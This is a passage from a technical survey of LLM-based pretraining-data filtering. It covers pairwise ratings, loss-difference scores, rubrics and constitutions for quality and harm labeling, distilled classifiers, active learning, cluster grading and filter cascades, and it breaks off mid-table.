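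Another approach is to show the model two documents and ask which is better. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5-turbo which of two texts had the better writing style, which contained more facts and trivia, which had more educational value, and which required more expertise to understand. The order of the texts can influence the answer, so they asked in both orders and averaged the results.

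The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, turns such choices into a rating s for each document. It assumes that the probability of choosing document B over document A depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_B − s_A)))

If B's rating is one point higher, the grading model has a 73 percent probability of choosing B, and if it is two points higher, 88 percent. Adding ten points to every rating would change none of these probabilities, so a rating of zero doesn't mark the boundary between good and bad text. The ratings can be calibrated in the narrow sense that a one-point difference correctly predicts how often the grading model would choose B, but they don't show whether either document is good enough to keep.

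A large collection has too many pairs of documents to compare them all, since even a million documents form about 500 billion pairs. Wettig and colleagues collected GPT-3.5-turbo's choices on 250,000 pairs for each criterion and trained a distilled classifier with 1.3 billion parameters to rate documents one at a time. Its ratings correctly predicted GPT-3.5-turbo's choices on new pairs more than 93 percent of the time.

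They had the model compare documents in pairs rather than grade each one, partly because of a small trial. They ranked ten documents by writing style themselves and measured how closely GPT-3.5-turbo's rankings matched theirs, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The model reached 0.79 when it compared pairs and 0.61 when it graded each document from 1 to 10.

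Later work suggests that much of this advantage came from the weakness of written grades. Licht and colleagues also found that comparisons beat written grades, but weighted averages of grades matched or beat comparisons on all three of their datasets, with far fewer calls to the model. In search, where a model scores documents for relevance to a query, *Likert or Not* (2025) found that grading documents individually on an 11-point scale was competitive with ranking many together. The better method also depends on the model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o did better with pairs, while smaller models often did better with single grades.

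For filtering, *DataMan* (2025) argues for grading documents individually because comparisons work badly when documents differ only slightly. If two documents are both acceptable, a developer wants to keep both, and forcing the model to choose between them adds little. *Introspective X Training* (2026) uses comparisons for heavily curated collections, where nearly every document gets a similar grade but comparisons can still put them in order. Seven comparisons per document were enough for a stable ranking.

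Comparisons now also need fewer model calls. *Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) labeled the two texts A and B and used the model's probabilities for those two letters, instead of asking for the same choice many times and counting the answers. On 500 test samples, this method differed from the repeated one by less than 0.03 on average and needed one twentieth as many calls.

### A difference in loss

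The last kind of score requires neither a question nor a grade. It compares how well two models predict the same document. One is a general model, and the other has specialized in the kind of text that the developer wants to find, such as harmful text. A model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token, which is also the logarithm of its perplexity. The score is the gap between the two losses:

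score = loss_general − loss_specialized

Suppose a document has a perplexity of 20 under the general model and 12 under the specialized one. The losses are 3.00 and 2.48, and the score is about 0.51. A high score means the extra training on harmful text made the document easier to predict, so it probably resembles that text.

The subtraction corrects a weakness of ordinary perplexity filters. A page full of spelling mistakes is hard for both models to predict, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Moore and Lewis, who in 2010 compared two simple models based on short word sequences. Chen and colleagues tried the method on CBRN content. They created the specialized model in two ways, by training a general model further on harmful documents and by putting harmful documents in a general model's prompt.

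Developers use the average difference per token as the score and set a threshold by experiment. They don't convert the score into a probability of harm because neither model describes harmful or ordinary text exactly, and small errors multiply with every token. In the example, the specialized model gives each token a probability about 1.67 times as high on average. Over a paragraph of 100 tokens, that makes the text about 10²² times as likely under the specialized model, which would imply near-certainty of harm if the models were exact.

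Averaging also introduces a bias. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), which uses differences in loss to choose examples for later training, found that its scores favored short examples. An average over fewer tokens varies more, so short texts are more likely to get extreme scores. To compensate, the method divides the examples into bins and takes the same number of the highest-scoring examples from each.

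### Thresholds, sampling and bands

The simplest way to use any of these scores is to set a hard threshold. The developer can fix the threshold at a particular score, as Ngo and colleagues did, or fix the share of documents to keep, as Sachdeva and colleagues did. Fixing the share needs no calibration, because only the order of the documents matters, but it keeps that share even if the whole collection is bad. Chen and colleagues picked 0.939 for their chosen classifier after training models at several thresholds and comparing what each had lost.

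Combining several thresholds removes more text than any one alone. Garrod and colleagues kept only documents that scored above the median for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. Sixteen percent of the documents passed, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if the three scores were unrelated, so the criteria overlapped only a little. A small model trained with the selected text averaged 39.0 percent on nine tests, against 38.1 percent for one trained with the original collection, though the researchers trained only one model on each.

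A low threshold makes sense when the developer has other ways to deal with mediocre text. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model grade passages from 0 to 5 and marked only those below 2 for removal. They used further models to clean or rewrite the remaining passages that needed it.

Weighted sampling gives lower-scoring documents a smaller chance instead of none. GPT-3's filter did this with a random draw for each document. Wettig and colleagues chose documents one after another without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

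exp(s / τ)

where s is the rating and τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is close to 0, the method simply keeps the highest-rated documents. When τ is very large, it chooses at random. At τ = 1, a document with a rating of 2 is 7.4 times as likely to be the next choice as one with a rating of 0. At τ = 2, it is only 2.7 times as likely.

To compare sampling with a hard cut, they selected 30 billion of 260 billion tokens in each way and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. The task average in this table covers ten tests, and perplexity is on held-out text from the full collection:

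| Criterion | Perplexity, top-rated only | Perplexity, sampled at τ = 2 | Task average, top-rated only | Task average, sampled at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts and trivia | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

Random selection gave a perplexity of 8.96 and a task average of 44.9. Keeping only the top-rated text gave a lower task average than random selection for two of the four criteria, while sampling never did. For educational value, the two methods had equal averages, but only sampling improved on random selection in all ten tests. Wettig and colleagues conclude that a selection needs variety as well as quality. The perplexity results partly reflect the test, because a model trained on a narrow selection predicts the full range of text less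 well.

*CritiQ* (2025), another filter based on comparisons, adopted the same sampling method. Sachdeva and colleagues kept only the top scorers because they expected the probability of "yes" to be a reliable measure of quality. Their good results show that this approach can work, but not that it beats sampling with the same scores. Sampling is a poor fit for hazardous text, because a developer who wants to keep weapons protocols out of a model has no reason to let a few through for variety.

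A third option is to sort scores into bands and treat each band differently, as the Olmo 3 team did when it dropped the lowest-scoring web text and repeated the highest. *Introspective X Training* divides its ratings at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles and gives each document one of five quality labels. Percentile bands contain fixed shares of the collection, so a document's label can change when the developer adds or removes other documents.

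## How are the instructions written?

A filter's instruction can be a single question or a document of several hundred lines. In either case, its author has to settle seven things, by choice or by default:

| Part | What the developer decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the selected text is for | Teaching school subjects |
| Criteria | What counts for or against a document | One point for introducing a concept from a school curriculum |
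| Borderline cases | What to do when a criterion is only partly met, or two criteria conflict | A useful lesson among advertisements still earns a point |
| Examples | Which sample documents to include, with the right answers | A news report on a riot, marked as harmless |
| Answer format | What the model has to output | A fixed phrase followed by a number |
| Amount of text | How much of each document the model receives | The first 4,096 tokens |
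| Reasoning | Whether the model explains itself before answering | A justification of up to 100 words |

A language model writes from left to right, so a justification can influence the score only if the model writes it first. Writing it first doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues found that explanations made averaged grades less accurate.

The model that assigns the grades and the distilled classifier that learns from them can receive different amounts of text. For its German collection, *Repetition over Diversity* gave a 70-billion-parameter model up to 4,096 tokens of each page, but apparently gave the classifiers only 1,024. If the useful part of a page comes after the first 1,024 tokens, the classifier is trained to give a high grade to text that doesn't justify it. The paper also used separate instructions for coherence, information value and educational quality, so that each could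 have a different threshold.

### FineWeb-Edu's rubric

Developers working in several languages have reused the instruction behind FineWeb-Edu, which comes from the company Hugging Face. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* changes it only by naming the language of the page. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, print the full text. It is a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and it measures how useful an extract would be for teaching schoolchildren:

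| Point | Requirement |
|---|---|
| First | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements |
| Second | Some educational content, but superficial, disorganized or mixed with other material |
| Third | Suitable for education and introduces key school concepts, but may be incomplete or too hard for grade school |
| Fourth | Highly relevant and clearly written, no harder than grade school, like a textbook chapter with exercises |
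| Fifth | Outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex or off-topic |

The model then has to justify its total briefly and end with a fixed phrase and the number, which a program can extract.

Penedo and colleagues tried several formats and found that adding up points worked best. They attribute this to the model being able to consider one criterion at a time, instead of choosing a single grade from a list of descriptions. But the five criteria overlap so much that they are closer to levels than to separate tests. A page that earns the fourth point will almost always deserve the third. The second criterion describes a weakness, so a model that applied it literally would deny that point to an excellent page.

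Other developers have changed the format. *Sample-Efficient Language Modeling with Linear Attention and Lightweight Enhancements* (2025) uses a version with separate points for qualities such as relevance, structure, readability and explanation, so a tidy and readable page could earn two points for its form alone. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which describes models for Portuguese, uses a single rating from 1 to 5. The lowest rating covers text that is uninformative, too short, badly formatted, meaningless or sexually explicit, so a rating of 1 doesn't show which of these problems a page has.

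Penedo and colleagues focused on schoolchildren to stop the model from favoring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. An accurate university lecture should get no more than 3 points, because the fourth point requires text no harder than grade school level. The lecture can therefore pass a threshold of 3 but should fail a threshold of 4.

Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, use the rubric to grade 460,000 random pages from one Common Crawl release. They trained the distilled classifier, a linear regression on embeddings, on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the other 50,000. With its output rounded to a whole number, the classifier had an F1 score of 82 percent at separating pages graded 3 or higher from the rest. They calculated this score by treating Llama's grades as correct, but the students who applied the same rubric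 for Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz graded more strictly than a later Llama model.

Running the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The selected pages contained 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the total. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold by training models on text selected at different thresholds. A threshold of 3 gave the best compromise between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and scores on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage.

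They then trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each collection. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb scored 33 percent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, they scored 57 and 46 percent. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open collection on that test, needed about 300 billion.

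Both tests consist of exam questions, which are close to the kind of text that scores highly on the rubric. The FineWeb-Edu model was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting ordinary web text, with a perplexity of 18.3 against 14.5 on a sample of Common Crawl pages. It did better on research papers, with 23.4 against 32.3.

### Instructions for single lines

In *FinerWeb-10BT*, Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) wrote an instruction for judging single lines, because a grade for a whole page can't remove a copyright notice from an otherwise good article. They sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, lines from 20,000 FineWeb pages, up to 15 consecutive lines at a time. The instruction told the model to mark each line "clean" or give a short label for what was wrong with it.

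The model created these labels as it worked, and could either reuse a label or add a new one. The researchers kept shuffling the list of labels so that its order would not affect the choice. After 328,472 lines, the model had created 547 labels, 142 of which it had used only once. Many lines with rare labels looked fine, so the researchers counted every line with a rare label as clean. They also dropped labels that the model had mostly given to good lines. The remaining 382 labels covered 14 percent of the lines. Another OpenAI model sorted these labels into eight categories, and the researchers corrected some of its choices by hand.

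This method saves the work of writing definitions, but it leaves the model to decide what to remove. The second-largest category was bibliographical references, which some developers would want to keep. The model also sometimes labeled mild expressions such as "shut up" as toxic.

Two people checked the labels on 726 lines. Their agreement with the model on whether a line was clean averaged 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They could see the model's labels, which may have raised the figure.

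Henriksson and colleagues then trained a distilled classifier to score each line on its own, without the neighboring lines that GPT-4o mini had received. In a 10-billion-token sample, 8 percent of the text scored below 0.5 and 25 percent scored below 0.9. They trained 124-million-parameter models on the original sample and on two filtered versions, one without the text below 0.5 and one without the text below 0.9. Models trained on either filtered version matched the original sample's best HellaSwag score with 32 percent less training. They did not compare their filter with random deletion, and results from such small models may not hold for larger ones.

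### Discussing harm and promoting it

A page on suicide prevention shares much of its vocabulary with a page that encourages suicide. An instruction to remove "content about self-harm" would apply to both. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a study from Microsoft, avoid this problem by using three levels. A Safe page is unrelated to the harm, a Topical page discusses it neutrally, and a Toxic page promotes it or helps someone commit it. The model assigns one of these levels for each of five kinds of harm:

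| Kind of harm | Topical | Toxic | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | History of riots and protests | Promotion of racial hatred | 73% | 61% |
| Ideological harm | Article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Deliberate health disinformation | 80% | 57% |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual-health advice | Sexual exploitation | 89% | 87% |
| Illegal activities | Tutorial on ethical hacking | Guide to financial fraud | 77% | 77% |
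| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery program for addiction | Promotion of anorexia | 59% | 83% |

The precision and recall are for GPT-4o's use of the Toxic label on 491 test pages. To find enough harmful pages, Mendu and colleagues first screened a million random pages with a broad instruction, which left about 50,000 candidates. They sampled these by topic, and two experts labeled the sample independently before discussing their disagreements. For toxic content of any kind, GPT-4o had 87 percent precision, 79 percent recall and an F1 score of 0.83. The figures for self-inflicted harm are less reliable because only 12 of the test pages were toxic in that category.

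Most of the difficulty in classifying hate and violence came from pages that reported a hateful statement without endorsing it. Under the three levels, such a page should be labeled Topical, but the model still has to recognize that the writer is only reporting the statement.

The score of 0.83 may be somewhat optimistic, because Mendu and colleagues repeatedly revised the instruction to improve GPT-4o's results on their evaluation set, although they also mention separate development data. The same instruction had an F1 score of 0.64 with Google's Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Google's open model Gemma 2 27B. They attribute the lower scores to having tuned the wording for GPT-4o. A developer who switches to another model therefore needs to test the instruction again, and probably rewrite it.

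The Topical level can keep a lot of text from being removed. GPT-4o labeled 3.9 percent of a million FineWeb pages as Toxic and 10.6 percent as Topical. A filter that couldn't tell the two levels apart might remove more than three times as many pages as one that removed only the Toxic ones.

Mendu and colleagues also trained a distilled classifier, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 pages that GPT-4o had labeled. It has 149 million parameters, reads up to 1,024 tokens and gives a level for each kind of harm. Its F1 score of 0.85 isn't comparable with GPT-4o's lower score, because the researchers tested HarmFormer against GPT-4o's labels and GPT-4o against human ones. On a separate set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI, the prompted GPT-4o scored 0.80 and HarmFormer 0.73. The study did not train a language model on text filtered by either method.

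### Constitutions

A constitution is an instruction that lists, in plain language, which kinds of content count as harmful and which count as harmless. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of a constitution that allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Listing harmless content matters because a ban on chemical weapons alone would leave it unclear how much ordinary chemistry is also banned.

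Anthropic used its constitution to generate training examples for classifiers that screen a chatbot's conversations. Chen and colleagues filtered pretraining documents by putting a constitution on CBRN content in the prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model as a classifier. On machine-written test documents, the prompted model had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small one 0.94. The prompted filter did worse in the training experiments. They suggest this may be because the definition of harm is too nuanced for simple prompting.

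Some constitutions are far more detailed. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe constitutions they wrote at the technology company Cisco for labeling chatbot conversations. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long and has ten parts, including a definition, boundaries with related categories, worked examples and rulings on unusual cases. A conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent and targeting behavior such as threats. One part gives a rule for doubtful cases, which is to flag a conversation only if all three elements are unmistakable.

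The extra detail made different models disagree much less often. With a one-paragraph definition, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether a conversation contained harassment in about 47 of every 1,000 cases. With the full constitution, they disagreed in 1.5 of every 1,000. Models can still agree on a wrong answer. The study also did not test web pages, so it is only indirect evidence about training-data filters.

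Long instructions help less when the model can't apply them fully. GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, disagreed with Opus several times as often as the larger models did. In 93 percent of those disagreements, Nano flagged a conversation that Opus had not, typically because it matched a harmful keyword and didn't apply the exceptions. Size isn't the only factor, since an open 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI built to apply written policies did about as well as the larger models on most labels.

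### Revising the instruction

Developers usually find the gaps in an instruction by trying it on real examples. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* describes one such procedure. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 uses the policy to label the same examples, without access to the experts' labels. The experts then review the cases where the labels differ, have GPT-4 explain its labels, clarify the policy and repeat the test. A difference may come from unclear wording or from a mistake by either GPT-4 or the experts.

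A random sample of examples may contain too few difficult ones. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to grade random web pages from 0 to 5 on several scales. GPT-4o gave 94 percent of them a 0 for toxicity, so a random sample of 100 would have about six pages with any toxic content. Educational grades were more varied, with 52 percent at 0 and about 10 percent at 3 or higher. To test their instructions for harmful content, Berlin and Swanda included many conversations that an earlier filter had flagged.

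A small test set can also help a developer choose the model and the language of the instruction. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 pages to compare models, wordings and prompt languages before labeling a larger dataset. Fifty were Romanian pages labeled by hand, and the other 50 were translated pages from FineWeb-Edu, added to get a better spread of grades.

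Berlin and Swanda look for ambiguous wording in a constitution without labeling everything by hand. They have models from different companies apply the same constitution. When the models disagree, an AI assistant traces the disagreement to a passage in the constitution and proposes an edit, which a person accepts, changes or rejects. They then rerun the test to check that the edit solved the problem without causing new ones.

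The first version of the harassment constitution missed 26 of about 40 harassing requests in a public test set. Seventeen of the 26 asked for invented, defamatory claims about named politicians, and this version had an exception for political criticism. A series of narrow edits raised the F1 score from 0.47 to 0.65. The edits were based on conversations outside the test set, so the improvement did not come simply from fitting the constitution to the test. The revised version still missed 48 percent of the harassing requests.

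Some of the remaining disagreements came from conflicting rules. For example, one rule flagged slurs while another exempted educational material, so a lesson that quoted a slur fell under both. Adding more examples of slurs would not settle such a case without also stating in the constitution which rule takes priority.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to remove product spam from a collection but keep product reviews. A first version of the instruction might be:

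> Decide whether this web page is product spam. You will receive its first 1,000 words.
>
> Remove pages whose purpose is to sell a product, such as shop listings and advertisements. Keep reviews that describe what a product is like to use.
>
> Remove: "Cheap kettles online! Kettle sale, best kettles, free shipping."
>
> Keep: "The kettle still boils quickly after six months, but the lid is loose."
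>
> First, explain your decision in one sentence. Then write KEEP or REMOVE on a new line.

This version has every part in the first table except rulings on borderline cases, such as a page called "The five best kettles for small kitchens". The writer has timed how long each kettle takes to boil a liter of water and warns that one handle gets hot, but every kettle also has a link to a shop that pays the writer a commission. One model might keep the page because it is a useful review, and another might remove it because the writer wants readers to buy something. The instruction has rules that could support either decision.

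The developer has to decide whether the commission matters. If the aim is to keep useful information about products, it doesn't, because the boiling times are just as informative either way. The developer could therefore replace the rule about the page's purpose, which the model has to guess, with one about its content:

> Keep a page if it gives at least one specific observation from using or testing a product, even if it has shop links or the writer earns a commission. Remove a page that gives only prices, specifications or general praise.

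Before using the new rule, the developer should try it on the earlier examples and some similar pages:

| Page | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Shop listing with a price and specifications | Remove | Remove |
| Blog post about a kettle that broke | Keep | Keep |
| Comparison with boiling times and commission links | Unclear | Keep |
| "Top ten kettles" list copied from manufacturers' descriptions | Unclear | Remove |
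| Shop listing followed by detailed customer reviews | Unclear | Keep, if the reviews start within the first 1,000 words |

The last page has sales text above the reviews, so a rule that keeps or removes whole pages can't save the reviews without the sales text. An instruction applied to each line could separate them. The revised rule would also keep an invented customer review that mentions a loose lid. Better wording might not prevent this, because the text alone may not show whether the reviewer used the kettle.

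## How is the method made affordable for trillions of tokens?

For each token it reads, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as much work, because the training program also has to calculate how to adjust every parameter. For N parameters and D tokens, this gives two rules of thumb:

reading ≈ 2 × N × D operations

training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

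Running an instructed filter with 7 billion parameters over 15 trillion tokens, about the size of FineWeb, takes 2 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 2.1 × 10²³ operations. If the filter keeps a tenth of the text, training a model of the same size on the result takes 6.3 × 10²² operations, less than a third as many as the filtering.

The filter needs more compute than this, because it also has to read its instruction and write an answer. Huang and colleagues include both by calculating compute as 2 × N × (tokens read + tokens written). Putting a 500-token instruction in front of every 1,000-token page would increase the compute by half, unless the developer processes the instruction once and reuses the stored result.

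How bad this looks depends on the model that the developer plans to train. If k is the share of text that the filter keeps, then

filtering cost / training cost = N_filter / (3 × k × N_model)

With k at 0.1, filtering takes less compute than training only if the filter has less than 0.3 times as many parameters as the new model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 1.5 trillion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter filter would add only a third to the training compute. The developer can also reuse the filter's verdicts. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), a model annotated a whole pretraining collection in about three days on eight graphics processors. The paper notes that the compute for annotation stays the same however large the trained model is.

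Most developers avoid the expense by having a large model label a small sample and a small classifier read everything else. Here is the arithmetic for a sample of 500,000 pages with 1,000 tokens each:

| Step | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model labels the sample | 70 billion | 500 million | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Small classifier trains on the labels | 100 million | 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
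| Small classifier reads the collection | 100 million | 15 trillion | 3 × 10²¹ |

The total is about 3.1 × 10²¹, or 5 percent of the training compute in the first example. Labeling uses only about 2 percent of that total, so there is little reason to label with a smaller model.

### Labeling a sample and training a copy

This procedure produced FineWeb-Edu's distilled classifier and those of *Tucano 2 Cool*. For the latter, a 32-billion-parameter model labeled 700,000 documents drawn from every source in proportion to its size. *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection* (Kong, Gunter and Pang, 2024), a study from Apple, tested how large each of the two models needs to be.

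They sampled 2 million documents from a web collection of 878 billion tokens and gave the middle 1,500 tokens of each to Llama-2-chat 70B, an open model from Meta. The instruction asked whether the text was educational and engaging for a college student, and allowed only yes or no. They trained classifiers of three sizes on the answers, filtered the collection with each, and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the selected text:

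| Classifier | F1 against the 70B model's answers | Average score of the trained model on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered text) | – | 58.1 |
| 85 million parameters | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| 302 million | 0.81 | 60.9 |
| 1 billion | 0.84 | 61.1 |

The smallest classifier delivered about 70 percent of the largest one's improvement while using less than a tenth of the compute to read the data. Using a smaller labeling model was a worse tradeoff. The average fell to 59.5 with labels from a 13-billion-parameter Llama and to 57.4 with labels from a 7-billion-parameter one, which was lower than with no filter. The 7-billion-parameter model had answered yes to about 98 percent of the sample, so a classifier could learn almost nothing from its labels. Adding five examples answered by the 70-billion-parameter model raised the average only to 58.6.

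Llama-2-chat 70B had labeled about a quarter of the sample "yes", and Kong and colleagues set the copy's threshold to keep the same share. They tried shares from 20 to 50 percent, and a quarter gave the best results.

In the larger experiment, filtering saved more compute than it used. By the rules of thumb, labeling the sample and running the largest classifier took about 2.2 × 10²¹ operations, if the classifier processed every document in full. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²². A model of that size trained on the filtered text matched one trained on unfiltered text with at most 70 percent of the training compute, which saved roughly six times the compute used for filtering.

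### Choosing which pages to label

Random sampling wastes labels when one answer is rare. In OpenWebText, a public collection of 9 billion tokens, GPT-4o labeled only about 2.5 percent of passages as being about AI. A random sample of 6,000 passages would contain about 150 such passages.

Zhang and Nowak (2024), in *SIEVE*, used active learning instead, which means that the half-trained copy's scores determine which passages the large model labels next:

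1. GPT-4o labels a random first batch.
2. The program trains the copy, a model with under 770 million parameters, on all the labels so far.
3. The copy scores new passages. The program estimates which score best separates GPT-4o's yes answers from its no answers, and draws an interval around that score.
4. GPT-4o labels only the passages that score inside the interval, which narrows as the labels come in.
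5. After a set number of new labels, the program returns to step 2. When the labeling budget runs out, the copy filters the whole collection.

Older versions of active learning pick the passages that score closest to 0.5. When one answer is rare, most of those passages have the common answer, so the copy still gets few examples of the rare one. Picking passages near the score that best separates the two answers gives a more even mix.

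The researchers tried five instructions. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the copy's accuracy on the passages GPT-4o accepts and on those it rejects. As a yardstick, they also sent the same passages to GPT-4o twice and compared its two sets of answers:

| Instruction | Share with the rarer answer | GPT-4o labels used | Copy's balanced accuracy | GPT-4o's, against its own earlier answers | Total cost |
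|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.5% | 6,000 | 95.7% | 95.5% | $210 |
| Climate | 4% | 7,500 | 96.7% | 96.6% | $220 |
| Politics | 13% | 60,000 | 95.6% | 95.6% | $570 |
| Mainstream knowledge | 17% | 100,000 | 91.0% | 92.4% | $900 |
| Text quality | 31% | 60,000 | 86.3% | 88.2% | $570 |

Running GPT-4o on all 13.5 million passages would have cost about $67,000 at 2024 prices. Zhang and Nowak advertise up to 500 filtering operations for the price of one GPT-4o call, but that figure covers only running the finished copy. Including labels and training, SIEVE was 74 to 320 times cheaper than GPT-4o.

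GPT-4o was harder to copy on the two vaguer instructions, where it was also less consistent with itself. For each of these, the researchers showed people 100 passages on which GPT-4o and the copy disagreed. The majority sided with the copy on 54 percent of the passages for one instruction and 53 percent for the other, which is too close to an even split to show that either model was better.

Most of the saving came from using a copy rather than from active learning. For the climate instruction, 7,500 labels chosen by active learning worked as well as 25,000 random ones, but the total cost fell only from $315 to $220 because running the copy on the collection cost $150 either way. Active learning saves more when the labeling model is more expensive. A later version of the paper, *GPT-4o as the Gold Standard* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), reports that SIEVE also improved on the best existing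 quality filters in the DataComp-LM setting.

### Labeling clusters instead of pages

Another approach needs no trained copy. In *TBDFILTERING*, a Google study, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) group similar texts and have a large model grade a few from each group. They first compute an embedding for every chunk of up to 2,048 tokens. A clustering program then repeatedly merges each group with its nearest neighbor, which produces a tree of large clusters that divide into smaller ones.

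Filtering starts at the top of the tree. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, grades up to 100 random chunks from a cluster on a scale of 0 to 5, and the program divides the average by 5. The program keeps the whole cluster if the result is above an upper threshold and discards it if the result is below a lower one. Otherwise, it repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside. With FineWeb-Edu's rubric, the thresholds were 0.1 and 0.2, so an average grade just above 1 out of 5 was enough to keep a whole cluster.

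This works if the tree contains fairly few clusters that are mostly good or mostly bad. Grades did vary less within smaller clusters than in the collection as a whole. The researchers also prove a guarantee: if the program ends up with K clusters after grading n chunks from each, then with probability 1 − δ the true average quality of the kept text falls short of the upper threshold by no more than

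√(ln(1.3K / δ) / n)

For 1,000 clusters, 100 grades per cluster and δ = 0.05, that margin is 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too wide to be much use in practice. The experiments used a less cautious statistical interval.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, from three public collections. Filtering improved average scores on eight tests by 1 to 5 percent, so a score of 40 would rise to between 40.4 and 42. FineWeb-Edu's classifier did worse than the clusters for the two smaller models and about as well for the largest. The researchers call this comparison inconclusive because a different model had supplied the grades for that classifier.

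The saving is also smaller than it sounds. Gemini graded less than 10 percent of the chunks, but FineWeb has 5.85 billion documents, so a share near 10 percent would require hundreds of millions of calls, compared with 460,000 for FineWeb-Edu.

Clusters are a poor tool for finding rare harmful pages. If 5 pages in a cluster of 1,000 chemistry pages are dangerous, a random sample of 100 would miss all 5 about 59 percent of the time. Even if the sample included one, the average would barely change, so the program would keep all 1,000 pages.

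### Cheap filters first

A developer can also let a costly model read documents, but only those that cheaper filters could not settle. The cost of such a cascade per token is

2 × (N₁ + p₂N₂ + p₃N₃ + …)

where p₂ is the share of text that reaches the second model, and so on. If a 100-million-parameter classifier passes 5 percent of the 15 trillion tokens to the 7-billion-parameter filter, the total is 1.35 × 10²² operations, about a fifteenth of the cost of having the large filter read everything.

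*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes a general form of the cascade in which the small model has two thresholds. The cascade rejects documents that score below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain ones in between to the large model. The developer sets both thresholds using a sample that the large model has labeled. *CascadeFilter* (2026) searches for the thresholds of all stages together and compares the candidates by total token cost.

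Once an early stage rejects a good document, no later stage can recover it. Three stages that each keep 95 percent of the good documents would together keep only 86 percent if their errors are independent. Kong and colleagues therefore wanted as few stages as possible.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports a large loss of useful pages. Its developers searched the web for pages that helped answer factual questions, then looked for those pages in their own data. Forty-one percent were missing from the raw collection, and the filters had discarded another 24 percent, which was about two in five of the useful pages they received. The redesigned cascade has lenient early stages, and its 8-billion-parameter classifier reads only about 5 percent of the collection. The cascade keeps about 95 percent of the relevant documents and uses less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that classifier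 on everything.

A developer who cares more about purity can make the early stages strict. For *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model only on material that an American elementary school might teach. Having Gemini Flash label all of FineWeb-Edu would have cost about $46 million, so they first rejected any page where more than 5 percent of the words are usually learned after age 12. They then applied a fastText classifier, followed by a transformer classifier that cost 50 times as much to run and processed about 266 million samples. On a test set of graded school texts, the pipeline let through almost nothing above elementary level, but it also rejected about 65 percent of the elementary texts. O'Brien and colleagues also put a cheap filter before an expensive one in their work on biological hazards.

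### Choosing a treatment for each page

Some pages can be kept as they are, and running every tool on them wastes compute. DataOrchestra, by Huang and colleagues, splits documents into chunks of up to 1,024 tokens and uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the orchestrator, to decide whether to drop each chunk, keep it unchanged or clean it. To clean a chunk, the orchestrator picks one or more of three tools. One deletes useless lines, another repairs damage such as broken tables, and the third adds explanations to technical text. The orchestrator also writes a specific instruction for each rewrite.

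To train it, they had a model with 235 billion parameters propose plans for chunks from 160,000 documents. They then ran the plans and removed any step that damaged the text or hardly changed it. This gave about 300,000 training examples.

They compared the results by training models with half a billion parameters. Compute is in units of 10¹⁸ operations, and none of these versions mixes unprocessed text back in:

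| Processing | Average on 11 tests | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 0 |
| Drop bad chunks only | 38.9 | 52 |
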